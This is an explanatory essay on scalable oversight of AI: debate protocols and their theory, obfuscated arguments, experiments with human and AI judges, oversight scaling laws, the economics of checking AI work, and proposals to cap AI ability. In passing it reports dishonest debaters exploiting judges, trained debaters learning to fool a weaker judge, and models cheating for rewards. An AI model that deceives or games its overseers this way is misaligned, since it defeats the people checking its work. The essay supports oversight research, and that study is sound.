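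Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second looks for mistakes in it:

1. The critic says that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function line by line to show that the result is right.
3. The critic objects to a single line, which uses a function from a shared library, and says that the library function doesn't do what the author assumes.
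4. The author quotes the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company's machines run a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up the version number. They don't need to read the rest of the program, because the author would have lost by conceding a point, and the critic would have attacked a weaker point if there had been one.

All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in a given setting.

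### What a limited judge could reach in theory

The theoretical case for debate compares the judge to a computer that can do only a moderate amount of work (the class P). If one AI system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can solve problems in NP, such as deciding whether any route through every city on a map is shorter than 500 km. Irving and colleagues prove that with two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

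Go shows why a second debater helps. A player can't prove that a position is winning by listing moves, because the opponent could answer each move in many ways. But if two perfect players finish the game from that position, even a novice can count the score and see who was right.

Counting is another example. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, which is two too many. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way. After at most 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. This takes no more than 168 divisions, while counting the primes directly would mean testing a million numbers.

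Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. Suppose an answer depends on a billion operations, each of which turns two yes-or-no facts into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads the operation's name, which takes 30 yes-or-no digits, plus its two inputs and its result, which take one digit each. Doing all billion operations by hand would take 32 years at one a second. To check the disputed one, the judge only has to relate three things, the two inputs and the result, which most adults can do.

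These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds any mistake, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE only an analogy, and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### The last step has to fit a person

Debate raises the ceiling on what people can oversee only if every dispute can be reduced to something a person can judge. Disputes about calculations always can be, but others may not, for the same reasons that it is unclear whether every task can be split into steps. An argument about whether a bridge is safe might come down to the strength of one bolt, which the judge can look up. Deciding whether a city should build the bridge might instead require weighing its cost, the traffic, the wildlife and the neighbours' wishes. If the judge has to relate all of these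 at once, and there are too many to handle, the debate has not reduced the dispute to something they can judge.

Splitting can also make an argument far too long. An AI system may reach an answer in a few steps by using ideas that people don't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could judge may have too many steps for the system ever to write out. Barnes and Christiano similarly note in *Debate update* that human experts are often right to be 90% confident in a conclusion that they couldn't justify to a layperson step by step. Part of their confidence comes from experience, which is hard to put into an argument.

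### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people in all three roles, often on questions about physics. They found several tricks that dishonest debaters could use, and changed the rules to prevent most of them. For instance, some debaters made a vague statement and decided later what it had meant. If the debaters are AI systems, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy can't adjust its answer to suit the rest of the debate because it has no record of it.

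They had no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments containing a mistake that both debaters know exists but neither can locate. For example, Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime, but nobody knew its factors until Cole found them in 1903. Between those dates, a dishonest debater could have argued that the number was prime because it had no factor below 100 million and none between 100 million and its square root, about 12 billion. The honest debater would have known that one of these claims was false, but not which one. If the debate kept halving the range, the honest debater would have had to guess correctly about 34 times in a row.

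In this example the honest debater could perhaps persuade the judge that factors are hard to find, so that failing to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano think realistic cases are worse, because sound and flawed arguments look much the same to the judge. Both are long chains of claims, and nearly every claim the judge checks is true. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

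In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win without unlimited computing power. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge, and this may again be impossibly long.

### Estimating instead of searching

In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

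Suppose Alice makes ten claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she has a nine in ten chance of gaining 0.1 points and a one in ten chance of losing 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the mistake hasn't helped her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can defend himself this way against any strategy of Alice's without using vastly more computing than she does, as long as she makes only a few claims at a time. Each additional claim multiplies their upper limit on the computing Bob needs by about eight.

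Bob can also use low estimates against an honest argument, so Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend on every detail, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Even with a 1% doubt about each study, the doubt about what most studies find is at most 4%. But in a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice loses, so the method errs on the side of rejecting good work.

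That is a serious restriction, because long proofs and large programs often depend on every step. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with each level of splitting. For arguments as stable as the one about the drug, the guarantee after five levels is only 1/4,096 of what is at stake in the last round. Training might need a huge number of debates to detect such a small advantage. Three new co-authors found and corrected an error in the theorem's original definition of stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

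### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that tested debate on 507 people. The questions came from ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as "mirror life", which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and then chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, taking three turns each of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a wrong belief about the topic.

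Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it finished only about nine points ahead.

Combining several people's answers helped more. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers took a vote among participants who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident people. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing. Among participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all participants. An overseer could therefore act on the confident judgments and send the others back for more debate.

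A judge who is right 58% of the time is still not much better than one guessing at random, but the debates were only a few hundred words long, too short to be expected to replace knowledge of the subject. A more basic limitation is that the participants lacked information, not ability, and could have found the answers with a search engine. The experiment shows that debate can correct false beliefs about unfamiliar facts, but it doesn't test whether people can judge work that would be too complex for them even if they had all the facts.

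### When the judge is also an AI

AI systems often stand in for people in these experiments because they are cheap and researchers can make the judge weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three.

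In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an AI model proposed solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether it was right. The problems were hard for the judge to solve. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Critics helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions, and made no measurable difference in the other two.

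The critic seemed to help when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what it said. Where debate failed, judges tended to repeat the critic's opinion without testing it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further arguments added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the theory that debate works by following one dispute down through many rounds, but the problems being judged may have been small enough for one good objection to settle.

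Earlier experiments had suggested that whether debate helps a judge depends on why the judge is having difficulty. In 2024, debate helped judges who couldn't see the text the debaters were quoting, but often made little difference when judges could see everything. A task too complex for its overseer is more like the second situation.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues found that oversight was less likely to succeed as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grew. This held in all four games they studied, in which one AI system tries to get something past another. They rated the systems as chess players are rated, then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points, which makes the stronger system about a ten-to-one favorite. Allowing for intermediate systems that each oversee the next, the success rate was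 52% in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden weakness in a program.

Another risk is that training may teach debaters to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of telling the truth. According to Carro and colleagues, two 2026 studies had different results. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training made models less likely to cheat for rewards than did a standard method in which an AI system gives the feedback.

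### When checking costs more than doing

Companies may use AI before reliable oversight exists. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, compares the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. A company automates the task if the machine costs less than a worker. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a budget that depends on how much a mistake would matter to the company. These two conditions divide tasks into four groups.

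| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine is cheaper than a worker** | "Safe industrial": machines do it and people check | "Runaway risk": machines do it and nobody checks properly |
| **A worker is cheaper than a machine** | "Human artisan": people do it and others can check | "Pure tacit": people do it and others can't readily check |

In the model, the cost of checking is the expert's wage multiplied by the time before a mistake would come to light, divided by the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in a thousandth of a second, while a bad investment may take years to fail, and somebody is liable in the meantime. More experience lowers the cost only if the wage rises by a smaller proportion. An expert who judges twice as fast but charges three times as much raises the cost by half.

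The top right corner of the table matters most for oversight. Suppose a person can write a safety report for $1,000 without serious mistakes. An AI system can write one for $5, but one in 100 of its reports contains a mistake that does $500,000 of damage, of which the company pays only $50,000. A thorough check costs $2,000. Using the AI report unchecked is the cheapest option for the company, at an average of $505. But the average cost including damage to others is $5,005, more than that of a human-written report or a checked AI report. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend making companies liable for more of the damage and limiting how much unchecked AI work they use.

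Catalini and colleagues expect the top right corner to grow. Computing gets cheaper, but people don't learn to check any faster, and they learn by doing the routine work that machines are taking over. If so, the ceiling on what people can oversee could fall even if nobody's natural ability changes. They also warn that having AI systems check one another creates false confidence if the systems have the same blind spots.

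However, the claim that human checking is the bottleneck is partly true by definition. When a program takes over a check, it counts as ordinary machine work in the model and no longer as checking. For example, reading Bun's code would have taken years of labour, but a million automatic checks in its tests made most of the job practical to verify. The size of the risky group depends on how often people can find such substitutes, which the model can't predict.

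### Limiting the AI instead

Another approach is to stop AI systems from getting too far ahead of their overseers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it in stages. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

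The proposal needs a measure of ability that still works on tasks too hard for people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and measuring it requires no human graders because the text itself contains the right answer.

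Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. A model could then become much better at long tasks while staying within the limit.

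Perplexity is also a poor guide to how far a model is ahead of people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, even though those models were far behind people at almost all useful work. The gap that matters to overseers is between what a system can do and what they can check. The debate experiments are meant to measure that gap directly, but so far they have mostly used questions with known answers.
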